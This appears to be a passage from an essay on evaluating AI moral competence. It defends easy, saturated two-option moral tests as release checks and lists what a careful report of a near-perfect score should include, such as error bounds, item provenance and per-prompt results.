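An easy test still has some value. Knowing that one shouldn't run people over, cheat or break promises without a reason is part of moral competence, and a model that didn't know it would fail any stricter test too. A saturated test is also partly a record of recent progress. Lazar writes that as recently as 2022, the idea that an AI system could have any such competence was fanciful.

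Models should also agree on clear cases if the test is good. Snoswell and colleagues reject a single right answer for most moral problems, but they make an exception for extreme cases, and low-ambiguity items are close to those. If careful models kept scoring 70% on supposedly obvious items, the labels or the format would be the first things to suspect.

A safety check doesn't have to rank models. A driving test is useful even though it doesn't identify the best driver and most experienced drivers would pass it. If the purpose is to keep a dangerous model from being released, a pass mark that every good model reaches is fine. Dropping the test because it is saturated would also remove the warning it gives when a new version gets worse.

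Some philosophers would say that giving reasons isn't always a sign of competence. Lazar borrows Bernard Williams's phrase to say that moral reasoning can involve "one thought too many". A driver who stops for a pedestrian without thinking is morally no worse than one who weighs the considerations first. If so, a verdict without reasons can count as evidence of competence in ordinary cases. This is a fair objection to always requiring justification, but it applies to dispositions to act. A model that picks "A" in a survey hasn't acted on its answer, and Snoswell and colleagues note that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether it behaves accordingly.

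The defence therefore works for the narrow claim that an easy test can show a model knows common norms and can apply them when somebody has laid out the choice. Developers who use such a test as a release check would still need to watch what the model does during a task.

### Reporting a saturated score

A careful report of a near-perfect moral score would include:

- **The number of mistakes and the bound.** "The model matched 683 of 687 labels, so its true disagreement rate on items like these is probably below 1.3%" is more informative than "99.4% moral accuracy".
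- **Where the items came from.** Readers need to know which model wrote the scenarios, who set the labels, how many drafts the annotators rejected and why, and whether any tested model comes from the same developer as the writer.
- **Results for each version of the prompt**, including the worst. An average can hide one wording that a model handles badly.
- **The mistakes themselves.** Four items fit on half a page, and reading them shows whether the model misjudged the case, misread the format or disagreed with a bad label.
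- **Comparisons only where the data support them.** The report should treat models whose gap is within the noise as unranked. If it calls them equal, it should give the margin and say when the researchers chose it. A ratio of mistakes is a better margin than a difference in points.
- **What the test left out.** For most two-option tests this includes the model's reasons, cases with irrelevant detail, disputed questions and actual behaviour. If the developers ran a harder or altered version, its score belongs beside the near-perfect one.
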